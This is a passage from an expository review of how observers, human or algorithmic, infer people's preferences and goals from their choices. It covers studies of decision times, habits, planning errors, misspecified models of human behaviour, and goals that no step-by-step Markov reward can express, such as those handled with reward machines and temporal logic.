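Gates and colleagues' model also provides another possible explanation for the outrage at Robert. If he hesitates between Johnny and the money, an observer may infer that he values them almost equally, which is shocking, whereas the same inference makes him seem fair if he hesitates between the two boys. Tetlock and colleagues argue instead that thinking about a taboo trade-off is itself a moral offence. To compare these explanations, researchers could tell observers that Robert takes a long time over every decision. If observers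 are inferring how much he values Johnny from his hesitation, their outrage should fall.

Observers learn less from decision times than from choices. Bavard and colleagues had 46 observers watch 16 people choose how to split points between themselves and someone else. When observers saw only the times, their final estimates of each person's preferred split correlated at 0.41 with the true one. When they saw the choices, the correlation was 0.84, and adding the times did not improve it. With times alone, observers also did worse than an ideal Bayesian observer would have.

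The same experiment comes close to testing whether people can infer an ideal value. If the total is fixed, a single welfare trade-off ratio can't represent someone whose favourite split is 60 points for herself and 40 for the other person, just as a single weight on temperature can't represent a preference for coffee at 60 degrees. Observers estimated these ideal splits well, but the researchers had asked them for a preferred split, so we don't know whether they would have thought in terms of an ideal without that prompt.

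### Money, fairness and reputation

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, by Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), models observers who attribute several social concerns to a person at once. The study uses a television game in which two players secretly choose whether to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

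In the model, Arthur has one weight on money, another on his dislike of getting more than Bella, and a third on his dislike of getting less. He also has a belief about what Bella will do. Suppose the pot is $100,000, we count in thousands of dollars, and his weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.5. If he is sure that Bella will split, splitting is worth 50 to him and stealing is worth 100 − 0.8 × 100 = 20, so he splits. If he thinks she is equally likely to steal, the figures are:

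- Split: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−0.5 × 100) = 0
- Steal: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10

Now he steals, though his concern for fairness hasn't changed. An observer who sees him steal must therefore consider both greed and distrust.

The full model has steps that this calculation leaves out. It puts amounts on a logarithmic scale, so each extra dollar matters less, and compares Arthur's winnings with what he expected. It also includes three weights on his reputation. To apply them, the model calculates what an onlooker would infer from each choice about his concern for money and fairness, and how much Arthur would mind that inference.

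Observers who saw a single choice made inferences similar to the model's. They thought Arthur cared less about money if he split than if he stole, and less about the risk of ending up with nothing while Bella took the pot. They also thought he was more averse to taking more than his share and cared more about looking fair.

Houlihan and colleagues then used the inferred weights to predict which emotions observers would expect him to feel. The model compares the outcome with what he wanted and expected, and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. If he split and Bella stole, for example, observers expected disappointment, envy and contempt. A version of the model with only monetary preferences couldn't explain observers' predictions of 20 emotions, nearly all of which also depended on inferred social concerns.

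The researchers fitted the link between these comparisons and emotion names to observers' answers, which accounts for some of the match. They acknowledge that much simpler models can predict whether players split or steal. The evidence for the extra weights therefore comes mainly from asking observers about motives and feelings. Someone who splits to be fair and someone who splits to look fair make the same choice, but an observer may expect them to feel differently afterwards.

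### Do people know how they choose, and can others tell?

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied how people make choices like our friend's. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the models that best fitted each person's choices.

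Only 40 per cent of participants seemed to use the full weighted sum that the additive utility model assumes. About half of those choosing homes relied on one attribute, compared with 15 per cent of those choosing films. People may simplify more when they make 100 choices about imaginary homes than when they are looking for somewhere to live. The steep-weights objection also applies, since it is hard to distinguish someone who looks only at size from someone who gives size an enormous weight. But the researchers checked that their method identified the right rule for simulated choosers.

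Participants knew their weights well. The weights they reported correlated with the weights that fitted their choices, on average, at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had expected a correlation of only 0.44 for homes. Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent described it completely correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

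Outside observers did worse than the original participants. Morris and colleagues showed new participants all the choices that one of the original participants had made, and paid them more for more accurate answers. The observers' estimates of the weights had average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The observers were also less likely than the original participants to identify the method.

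The people who made the choices had probably noticed something about their own thinking that the choices didn't reveal. Demographic similarity made almost no difference to observers' accuracy, but it should have helped if the people choosing had instead relied on general knowledge about how people like themselves choose.

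## Does a strange choice show an unusual reward or poor planning?

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 4 now or wait ten steps for a reward of 10, and she takes the 4. If her discount factor is γ, the later reward is worth 10 × γ¹⁰ to her when she chooses, which is less than 4 whenever γ is below about 0.91. So she may be impatient. But the 10 is only the observer's guess at the later reward's value to her before discounting. If γ is 0.95, her choice makes sense as long as that value is less than 6.7. One choice can't show whether she is impatient or values the later reward less than the observer guessed.

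She may also plan fewer than ten steps ahead, wrongly believe that the later reward probably won't come, or take whatever comes first out of habit. An observer might be able to tell these explanations apart by changing the offer. Each row of the table describes an agent who would be perfectly patient and wait for the 10, except for one peculiarity.

| Why she took the 4 | Offered 10 after five steps | Offered 50 after ten steps | Learns that the 10 is certain to come |
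|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient (γ = 0.9) | Waits | Waits | Takes 4 |
| Wants the later reward 30 per cent as much as the observer thinks | Takes 4 | Waits | Takes 4 |
| Plans only eight steps ahead | Waits | Takes 4 | Takes 4 |
| Thinks the later reward has a 30 per cent chance of coming | Takes 4 | Waits | Waits |
| Takes whatever comes first | Takes 4 | Takes 4 | Takes 4 |

Every row is different, so three more choices would show which explanation is right. But this works only because the table has five rows. A real person might at once be a little impatient, a little forgetful and not very keen on the later reward.

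### Any reward fits any behaviour

Even when an agent plans perfectly, many rewards fit what she does, as the walk to the café showed. The problem is much worse if the observer doesn't know how she plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a "planner" as whatever turns an agent's reward function into her policy, including all her biases. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the proof already assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

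The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. By this measure, these are among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour:

- She wants nothing, and would act this way whatever she wanted.
- At each step she wants to do exactly what she does, and she never looks further ahead.
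- At each step she dislikes exactly what she does, and she always does what she dislikes most.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, and these three contain almost nothing else. A sensible explanation probably needs more, such as how strong each of her biases is in each situation. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are more complex, but they don't prove it. Their results also depend on a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

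We also can't use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite. Suppose the agent who took the 4 hates both rewards, valuing them at −4 and −10, and always picks the worse option. With γ at 0.9, the later one is worth about −3.5 now, so the −4 is worse and she takes it. This explanation is hardly more complex than saying that she likes both rewards and is impatient.

Nobody would take it seriously, though, and Armstrong and Mindermann point to this kind of agreement in reply to their own result. People constantly judge what others want and how rational they are, and their judgements often match. They must therefore share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and these assumptions can't come from observation and a preference for simple explanations alone. But people could agree and still be wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study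 in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

With suitable assumptions, an observer can learn a lot even from someone who chooses badly. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies one-off decisions between two options under uncertainty. The observer tries to infer how someone weighs one kind of mistake against another, such as a doctor treating a healthy patient or missing a sick one. The paper gives conditions under which the observer can recover this trade-off exactly, even if the decisions aren't optimal. More uncertain decisions make this easier, because doctors with quite different priorities would treat the same patients if every case were clear-cut.

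Knowing how the agent reached her decision would also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker, but Bob is playing confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that he must have the better hand. These two rewards are opposites, but they lead to the same action. Anyone who could see which calculation Alice made would know whether she wanted to win or lose.

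### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman) tested some of the assumptions people make. It modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient the agent is. An agent who discounts this way can change which of two rewards she prefers as they get closer, which never happens with a constant discount factor. For example, she might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

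Suppose k is 1 and Alice sets out for a vegetarian café five steps away, where lunch is worth 15 to her. After three steps she will pass a doughnut shop, where lunch is worth 6. At the start, the café is worth 15/6 = 2.5 and the doughnuts 6/4 = 1.5, so she heads for the café. But at the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café only 15/3 = 5, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but knows she would give in too. She takes a seven-step route that avoids the shop, because at the start the café is still worth 15/8 ≈ 1.9 by that route, more than the 1.5 for the doughnuts.

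In one experiment, 120 people saw routes like these. They knew that the agent had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier trips suggesting that she preferred the café. They then rated four explanations, including wanting variety and enjoying a long walk. They gave the highest rating to giving in to temptation for Alice's route and to avoiding temptation for Beth's.

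Other participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or ordinary preferences. For example, Alice might not have known about a closer doughnut shop, or might have liked this one better, and Beth might have been on her way to a noodle shop and found it closed. The researchers' model also gave temptation less weight here, because only a narrow range of rewards would make Alice set off for the café and then give in. So people can explain a detour by temptation, but they seem to favour doing so mainly when they already know what the agent likes and that she isn't mistaken.

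In the last experiment, fifty people saw an agent go to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route, and were asked directly which she preferred. Of these, 54 per cent chose the café, and the model gave this preference a probability of 59 per cent. With so few participants, 54 per cent isn't distinguishable from an even split. But anyone who just counted her choices would have said that she preferred doughnuts, so about half the participants must have been doing something else. The paper mentions procrastination as another result of inconsistent discounting, but no experiment tested how observers interpret it.

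### Habits

Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, asked whether observers take a person's habits into account. They showed 264 people a map on which someone repeatedly took the shortest route home from work. Then a new shortcut opened. Among those who had seen the person take the old route twice, 94 per cent predicted that the person would take the shortcut, compared with 86 per cent of those who had seen it eight times.

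Participants then learned that the person had stuck to the old route. Of those who had seen two trips, 43 per cent explained this by habit or routine, as did 57 per cent of those who had seen eight. An observer who assumes good planning would instead have to conclude that the person likes that route for some other reason.

Observers apparently use habits more readily to explain choices than to predict them. When a question about a commuter called Bob mentioned habits, participants thought he became more likely to miss the shortcut the longer he had been commuting, but even after 100 days they put the chance at only about half. When the question didn't mention habits, the number of days made no significant difference to their estimates. Gershman and colleagues cite a virtual maze study in which most participants overlooked half of the available shortcuts after nine repetitions. Observers may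 therefore expect too much planning, although Gershman and colleagues note that they didn't measure how often real commuters miss shortcuts.

People predicted habits more readily in a story about a door. A man starts a new job, and someone warns him that his office doorknob will jam if he turns it anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average prediction was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise.

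In another version, he turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office all day. Anyone who assumed he had planned this would have to attribute a very unpleasant reward function to him. When he was used to turning doorknobs anticlockwise, only one of 41 participants thought he had wanted to trap his colleague, and 32 attributed it to habit. When he was used to turning them clockwise, five thought he had done it on purpose and 27 called it an accident. Participants also thought he deserved less blame if he had the anticlockwise habit.

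Participants' predictions also depended on his speed. If his doorknobs at home turned anticlockwise, the average prediction was 33 when he was in a hurry and 64 when he hesitated first. Participants also expected more errors when he was thinking hard about a meeting. This complicates the research on decision times, in which a quick choice suggested a strong preference, because a quick choice can also come from habit and may then reveal little about what the person wants now.

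### Bad plans and unnoticed shortcuts

Softmax assumes that the agent knows how good each action is, so it gives almost no probability to some common mistakes, such as locking yourself out of your house. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposed a model of an agent who can go wrong in three ways. She may plan only a few steps ahead, do something she didn't intend, or temporarily confuse her goal with a similar one.

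In the first experiment, 18 people watched an agent try to collect one of three gems in a maze. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one animation, the agent used a key to open the first of two doors in front of a red gem without first collecting the other keys, so it got stuck at the second door.

As soon as she opened the first door, observers concluded that she wanted the red gem, even though they could see she would never reach it. At that moment, the softmax model became less confident in the red gem and moved towards a yellow gem that needed no key, because an agent who had planned the whole route to the red gem would hardly ever waste the key. The new model shifted towards the red gem, as people did. Across all 16 animations, its inferences correlated at 0.87 with people's average judgements. When the agent had merely taken a few false steps, simpler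 models that allowed only for unintended actions did slightly better.

A second experiment tested confused goals. When an agent trying to spell "pear" with lettered blocks stacked them as "paer", people recognised the word she intended before she corrected the order. In both experiments, the agent wanted one thing from a short list, so the results show that observers can infer an agent's goal despite a mistake, but not whether they can judge how much the agent wants it.

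An agent may also plan well but misunderstand where she can go. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, used mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blue blocks. Some blocks had a lighter notch that people could walk through, but not everyone noticed the notches. A person who didn't would walk around the whole block, or give up on a goal that seemed walled in.

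The researchers showed 100 participants the paths that four people took through three mazes. Participants said whether each person knew about the notches and whether that person preferred the pink goal to the yellow one. The table shows how many participants got the preference right.

| What the person knew and wanted | Correct answers about the preference |
|---|---|
| Knew about notches, preferred pink | 99% |
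| Knew about notches, preferred yellow | 98% |
| Didn't know about notches, preferred yellow | 98% |
| Didn't know about notches, preferred pink | 70% |

Three of the four cases were easy. In the hard case, only one of the three mazes had a route to the pink goal that didn't use a notch, and the person went to the yellow goal in the other two. A model that considered only rewards inferred with high confidence that this person preferred yellow. A model that also considered the person's understanding inferred the correct preference, pink, as most participants did.

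Participants learned from the instructions that people might miss the notches, and that everyone would go to their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. Despite this help, 30 per cent got the hard case wrong, perhaps because they counted visits. The average judgements correlated at 0.97 with the model that included both rewards and understanding, and at 0.76 with the model that included only rewards. But each correlation is based on only four cases, so the hard case accounts for most of the difference.

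### What happens when the observer misjudges the planner?

An observer who is wrong about how someone plans will usually be wrong about what they want. Even a small error can matter a great deal over long horizons. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a reward of 4 now and some later reward. The observer must guess her discount factor to infer what the later reward will be worth to her when it arrives, and an error in that guess distorts the estimate more as the delay grows.

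| Wait for the later reward | Inferred worth if the observer assumes γ = 0.9 | Inferred worth if the observer assumes γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 10 steps | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| 50 steps | 776 | 52 |

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated agents with many different biases and had a program infer their rewards. When the program assumed that a biased agent was making only random errors, its estimates could be worse than its prior, the estimate it started with before seeing any behaviour. For example, a short-sighted agent heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for it to consider. A program that allows only for random errors infers that the small reward must be worth almost as much as the large one. Seeing more behaviour of this kind makes the program more confident in its mistake, because random errors would rarely repeat.

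In many cases, the program did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias in the agent, even at the wrong strength, than when it used the noisy model.

Some biases even made the rewards easier to infer. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much they cared about speed, so the program learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, and the others merged. Observing these three-step planners halved the program's uncertainty about their rewards. Similarly, the agent's mistake in wasting her key helped observers see which gem she wanted. However, the driving program was given the exact number of steps each driver planned ahead, which a human observer would have to guess.

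Chan and colleagues' noisy model described the agents poorly. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked what happens when the observer's model of the agent is only slightly wrong. They proved that, in the worst case, the inferred reward can still be very far from the true one. Their proof uses an agent who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, except in the actions the observer happened to see. Real people are unlikely to have biases like that.

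For more ordinary agents, they proved a limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the agent's real choice probabilities are from those the observer assumes, and c measures how sharply behaviour points to one reward over others. If a better model of the agent halves D, the limit halves too. The proof assumes that the right model would identify a single reward, so it leaves out the ambiguity that remains even with a perfect planner. It also requires, roughly, that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which this condition fails.

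They also worked out how large D can be if the observer has the wrong discount factor. The limit is proportional to the error in the discount factor, but it rises steeply as either the true or the assumed value approaches 1. It is 45 times higher for an observer who mistakes 0.9 for 0.95 than for one who mistakes 0.5 for 0.55. Rane and colleagues give a similar limit on the loss from ignoring an agent's misunderstanding of her surroundings, and it is 110 times higher at a discount factor of 0.99 than at 0.9. These are upper limits, so the actual errors may be much smaller, but they mean the reassuring result is weakest for patient agents with distant goals.

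Hong and colleagues also tested real behaviour, using ten people who played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. A program tried to infer the pad's location from their flying. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed near-perfect flying misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the program's model of flying more like the players' actual flying, its guesses steadily improved, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward. But they improved the model by mixing in a copy of the players' own behaviour, whereas an observer who has only seen someone crash has to work out what went wrong.

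## Which goals cannot be written as rewards added up step by step?

Suppose our friend wants to post a letter after buying a stamp for it. Her home, the shop and the postbox are each one step from a crossroads. She always buys a stamp at the shop and always posts the letter at the postbox, and walking carries no penalty. The observer treats her location as the whole state, and assumes she gets a reward of *a* for her first visit to the shop and *b* for her first visit to the postbox.

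Without discounting, both orders are worth a + b. With a discount factor γ, she reaches the crossroads first, one errand a step later, and the other errand two steps after that:

- Stamp first: γa + γ³b
- Letter first: γb + γ³a

The difference is γ(1 − γ²)(a − b), so the return is higher for whichever order puts the larger reward first. The observer can predict the right order by assuming that a is 2 and b is 1. With γ at 0.9, the return is 2.53 for buying the stamp first and 2.36 for posting the letter first. But these rewards describe a woman who likes buying stamps more than posting letters and wants the larger reward sooner. If the shop moves to three steps from the crossroads, the returns become 1.94 and 2.08, and the observer wrongly expects her to post the letter without a stamp.

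These rewards also make each errand worth something by itself, even though she has no use for a spare stamp or an unstamped letter. If going only to the shop is worth nothing, a must be zero, and if going only to the postbox is worth nothing, b must be zero. Doing both in the right order is then also worth nothing.

Rewarding particular steps, such as the one from the crossroads to the postbox, doesn't help. If she finishes at the crossroads, both routes consist of the same two round trips, one to the shop and one to the postbox. If each round trip earns no reward on its own, the two together earn none in either order.

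### Adding a memory

As with the parcel, the observer can fix this by adding to the state whether she has a stamp. Reaching the postbox can then give a reward of 1 with a stamp and 0 without one. The rule about first visits already used a little memory, because her location doesn't show whether she has been there before. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* that rewarding only the first achievement of a goal takes one extra bit of information in the state. Other goals need more memory. In one of their examples, a care robot should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, so the state has to include the time since the last pill.

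Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a compact way to write such memories down. A reward machine has a small set of memory states, and rules that say how an event changes the memory and what reward it brings. The machine for the letter starts in the state "no stamp":

| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stamp | Reaches the shop | Has stamp | 0 |
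| No stamp | Reaches the postbox | Letter wasted | 0 |
| Has stamp | Reaches the postbox | Letter posted | 1 |

Any other event leaves the memory unchanged and gives no reward. If she goes to the shop first, the machine moves to "has stamp", stays there while she goes back across the crossroads, and moves to "letter posted" at the postbox, with a reward of 1. With γ at 0.9, that route is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. If she goes to the postbox first, the machine moves to "letter wasted", and buying a stamp afterwards changes nothing, so the route is worth 0. Either errand alone is also worth 0, and moving the shop can't reverse the order in which she must do them.

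The reward is still Markov if we count the machine's memory as part of the state. An ordinary Markov reward is a machine with only one memory state. But a machine with a fixed number of memory states can't count without limit. Suppose our friend wants to post exactly as many letters as she buys stamps. A machine with only enough states to count ten spare stamps can't record an eleventh.

### Goals as formulas

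Temporal logic is another notation for goals that depend on order. It adds words such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, and a formula is true or false of a whole trajectory. Here are three examples:

| Formula | In plain English |
|---|---|
| eventually (stamp and eventually post) | At some point she buys a stamp, and later she posts a letter. |
| (not post) until stamp | She buys a stamp, and posts nothing before then. |
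| always (open implies eventually close) | Whenever she opens the door, she later closes it. |

The first formula allows her to waste an unstamped letter, as long as she then buys a stamp and posts another. The second doesn't allow her to waste a letter, but it is also true of someone who buys a stamp and never posts anything. Together, the two formulas describe the same goal as the machine. The third formula is based on an example from Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*.

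Some versions of the logic describe what has already happened. In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove used formulas with "previously" and "since" to say when an agent should receive a reward. For example, our friend could receive one if she is at the postbox and has kept the letter dry since buying the stamp. A program can then translate the formulas into a Markov decision process with extra states, as in the work of Thiébaux et al. and Brafman et al.

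*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that temporal logic and Markov rewards can each express some preferences that the other can't. In a world without chance, a single temporal logic formula can only sort trajectories into those that satisfy it and those that don't, whereas a reward can rank three routes as good, mediocre and bad.

### A different drink each time

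Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied what Markov rewards can express when the states are already fixed. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they proved that there are some tasks no Markov reward can express.

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state. For example, an office worker might choose tea or coffee at her morning break and again in the afternoon, and want a different drink each time. Tea and coffee earn rewards t₁ and c₁ in the morning, and t₂ and c₂ in the afternoon.

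| Morning | Afternoon | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Coffee | t₁ + γc₂ |
| Coffee | Tea | c₁ + γt₂ |
| Tea | Tea | t₁ + γt₂ |
| Coffee | Coffee | c₁ + γc₂ |

The first two returns add up to the same total as the last two for any rewards and discount factor, so the two varied days can't both be better than the two unvaried ones. The same problem arose with the patient who needed exactly one of two painkillers, and a feature for taking both drugs together solved it. Here the drinks come hours apart, so a feature for the combination would need the afternoon's state to record the morning's drink.

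Rewards added up step by step can sometimes rank every acceptable outcome above the unacceptable ones, even when they can't make all the acceptable outcomes equally good. Suppose the worker accepts any day except one with two coffees. If the other three kinds of day must have equal total rewards, a day with two coffees must have the same total too. But if they only have to be better than two coffees, a reward of 1 for each tea and 0 for each coffee is enough.

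Abel and colleagues give another example that sounds even simpler, in which an agent must always move in the same direction across a grid, but any direction will do. A reward that makes north, south, east and west all optimal in every square also makes it optimal to zigzag.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also gives an efficient method for checking whether a Markov reward can express a given task, and for constructing one if it exists. The paper's experiments apply this method to small environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures therefore aren't confined to a few contrived examples, but the experiments don't show how common they are among people's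 goals, since people don't choose their goals at random.

These failures matter less if an observer only needs to explain a single policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. Our friend with the letter doesn't meet this condition if the state is only her location, because at the crossroads she turns towards the shop the first time and towards the postbox the second.

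### Priorities, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate mostly set a harder test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. They prove that if an agent has several aims, each with its own reward, a single Markov reward can rank the policies correctly only if it is a weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out strict priority orders, minimum thresholds and judging a policy by whichever aim it serves worst.

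In the choice of a flat, steep weights could imitate a strict priority order because safety came in whole points. They can't do so here because policies can involve chance. One policy might lead to a safer flat with only a slightly higher probability than another, so expected safety can differ by any fraction of a point, and no weight on safety is large enough to make every such difference outweigh the other features.

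Caution about the total return causes a different problem. Suppose someone plays two games, can win 4 in each, and values her total winnings at their square root. Her first win is worth 2. A second win brings the total to 8, whose square root is 2.83, so it adds 0.83. Winning the second game is therefore worth 0.83 if she won the first and 2 if she lost it, and no fixed reward can match both values. Skalse and Abate prove that with a discount factor of at least 0.5, a Markov reward can't represent any of the standard formulas for this kind of caution. Their proof covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. But if the agent can never return to a state or reach it by two routes, the current state is enough to tell what happened before, and a suitable reward can exist.

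Other goals concern what an agent is able to do. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Suppose our friend avoids a park with a one-way gate because she always wants to be able to get home. An observer who knows the town can express this with an ordinary reward by penalizing every place from which she couldn't get back. If the council replaces the gate with one that opens both ways, the penalties become wrong, though her goal hasn't changed. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express a modal task in any one known environment, but that, except in trivial cases, no single reward can express it in all environments. This weakens one of the main reasons for inferring a reward, which is to predict what someone will do when circumstances change.

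### Two aims with different discount factors

Two Markov rewards with different discount factors can add up to a reward that isn't Markov. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. Play has a reward of 0.5, and its discount factor is 0.5 because she cares mostly about having fun today. Work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. She values a plan by adding its discounted rewards from play and work.

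| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

Her best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow she faces the same table, so she plays again, and ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans. An observer who assumed a single reward and discount factor would conclude that she prefers play to work.

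Here the change of mind comes from adding aims that each have a constant discount factor, whereas Alice's detour to the doughnut shop came from hyperbolic discounting of a single reward. Pitis proves that the problem is general. If the aims can have different discount factors, no Markov reward for the combination satisfies all three of these conditions: the combined preferences obey the usual axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, the person's preferences today about tomorrow match those she will have tomorrow, and she is indifferent between two prospects whenever they are equally good for each of her aims.

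The repair needs only one extra number for each aim, a weight that she multiplies by that aim's discount factor each day. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so she keeps to her plan.

An observer may therefore see two people with the same tastes behave differently because one made her plan yesterday and the other is making it today. People may also not feel bound by old plans. Pitis objects that full consistency lets the first day's preferences decide everything that follows, and proposes a compromise in which the influence of earlier weights gradually fades.

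### Can a richer state always fix it?

We can make many of these rewards Markov by adding information to the state, such as the stamp, the morning's drink, the winnings so far, or the weights on work and play. The counterexamples depend on the state omitting this information. Abel and colleagues accept this, and explain that they took the states as given because they wanted to know what Markov rewards can express in a fixed environment.

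Recording the history in the state doesn't solve the problem for every goal, though. Skalse and Abate's result about several aims holds for any choice of states, so a strict priority order still can't be written as a single reward. For modal tasks, the state would have to include a description of which moves are possible.

Even where adding memory to the state helps, the observer still has to guess what the state should record. Recording which of ten places the agent has visited multiplies the number of states by 1,024, and she could visit all ten in 3,628,800 different orders. If the state includes her whole history, no state occurs twice on a trip, so the observer learns little that applies to new trips.

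Suppose the observer has seen our friend go once to the shop and then to the postbox. She may have needed a stamp, liked running errands in that order, or been waiting for the postbox to come into the shade. A reward that depends only on location might also explain the trip, if she likes the shop more. The observer could learn more on a day when the friend leaves home with a stamp in her bag. She will go straight to the postbox if she went to the shop only for a stamp, but she will still go to the shop first if she likes that order.

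The number of possible machines also grows quickly, because each combination of a memory state and an event can lead to any memory state. With three memory states and three kinds of event, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to arrange the transitions, and with four of each there are more than four billion, even before choosing any rewards. Many of these differ only in how we label the states, but removing the duplicates still leaves too many for an easy search. *FORM* (2025), which presents a method for learning reward machines, notes that the usual approach quickly becomes infeasible as states and events are added. A human observer would need strong expectations about which events are worth remembering. Whether people attribute ordered goals to others at all is a separate question for experiments.

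### Inferring the memory from behaviour

Early research on such rewards mostly assumed the goal was known and studied how to achieve it. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) instead tries to learn the reward. Many later programs learned reward machines from observed rewards, but someone watching a friend can't see the friend's rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), several of these approaches also handle noisy rewards poorly.

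*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) presents a method that learns reward machines from behaviour alone. If an agent in the same place acts with different probabilities after two different histories, those histories must have led to different memory states, as with our friend at the crossroads. The method collects such pairs of histories and searches for the smallest machine that assigns the two histories in each pair to different states. In one example, an agent patrols four rooms in a fixed order.

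The program can provably recover a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one, as long as it is given an upper limit on the number of memory states and the agent's choice probabilities after long enough histories. It can't distinguish between machines that produce the same behaviour. If the only road to the postbox ran through the shop, for example, our friend would take the same route whether or not she cared about the order.

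The proof assumes much more information than an observer usually has. Someone who saw our friend turn towards the shop once and towards the postbox once couldn't be sure she was following an order, because a softmax agent with no preference between them would also turn both ways. Only a consistent pattern over many mornings would distinguish the two explanations. The program is also given the room each location belongs to, so it doesn't have to work out which events might matter.

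Shehab and colleagues also discuss programs that infer temporal-logic formulas from demonstrations. A few demonstrations fit many formulas. Our friend's trip, for example, fits both "buy a stamp before posting" and "eventually reach the postbox". Researchers therefore usually restrict the search to certain templates, and the programs may need many examples labelled as satisfying or violating the goal.

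*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops the assumption that the program is told which events occur where. The program receives only the agent's locations and policy, and must infer both the relevant events and the reward machine. It can reduce the data it needs by querying what the agent would do if a trajectory continued in a particular way, much as a person could ask our friend where she would go next if she found the shop shut.

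## Do people attribute goals whose steps must come in a certain order?

Baker and colleagues begin their 2009 paper on inverse planning with a woman who is walking down a street, then stops, turns round and runs back the other way. They suggest three explanations, and only the last gives her a goal with steps. She may be taking a rather erratic route to her destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to the next.

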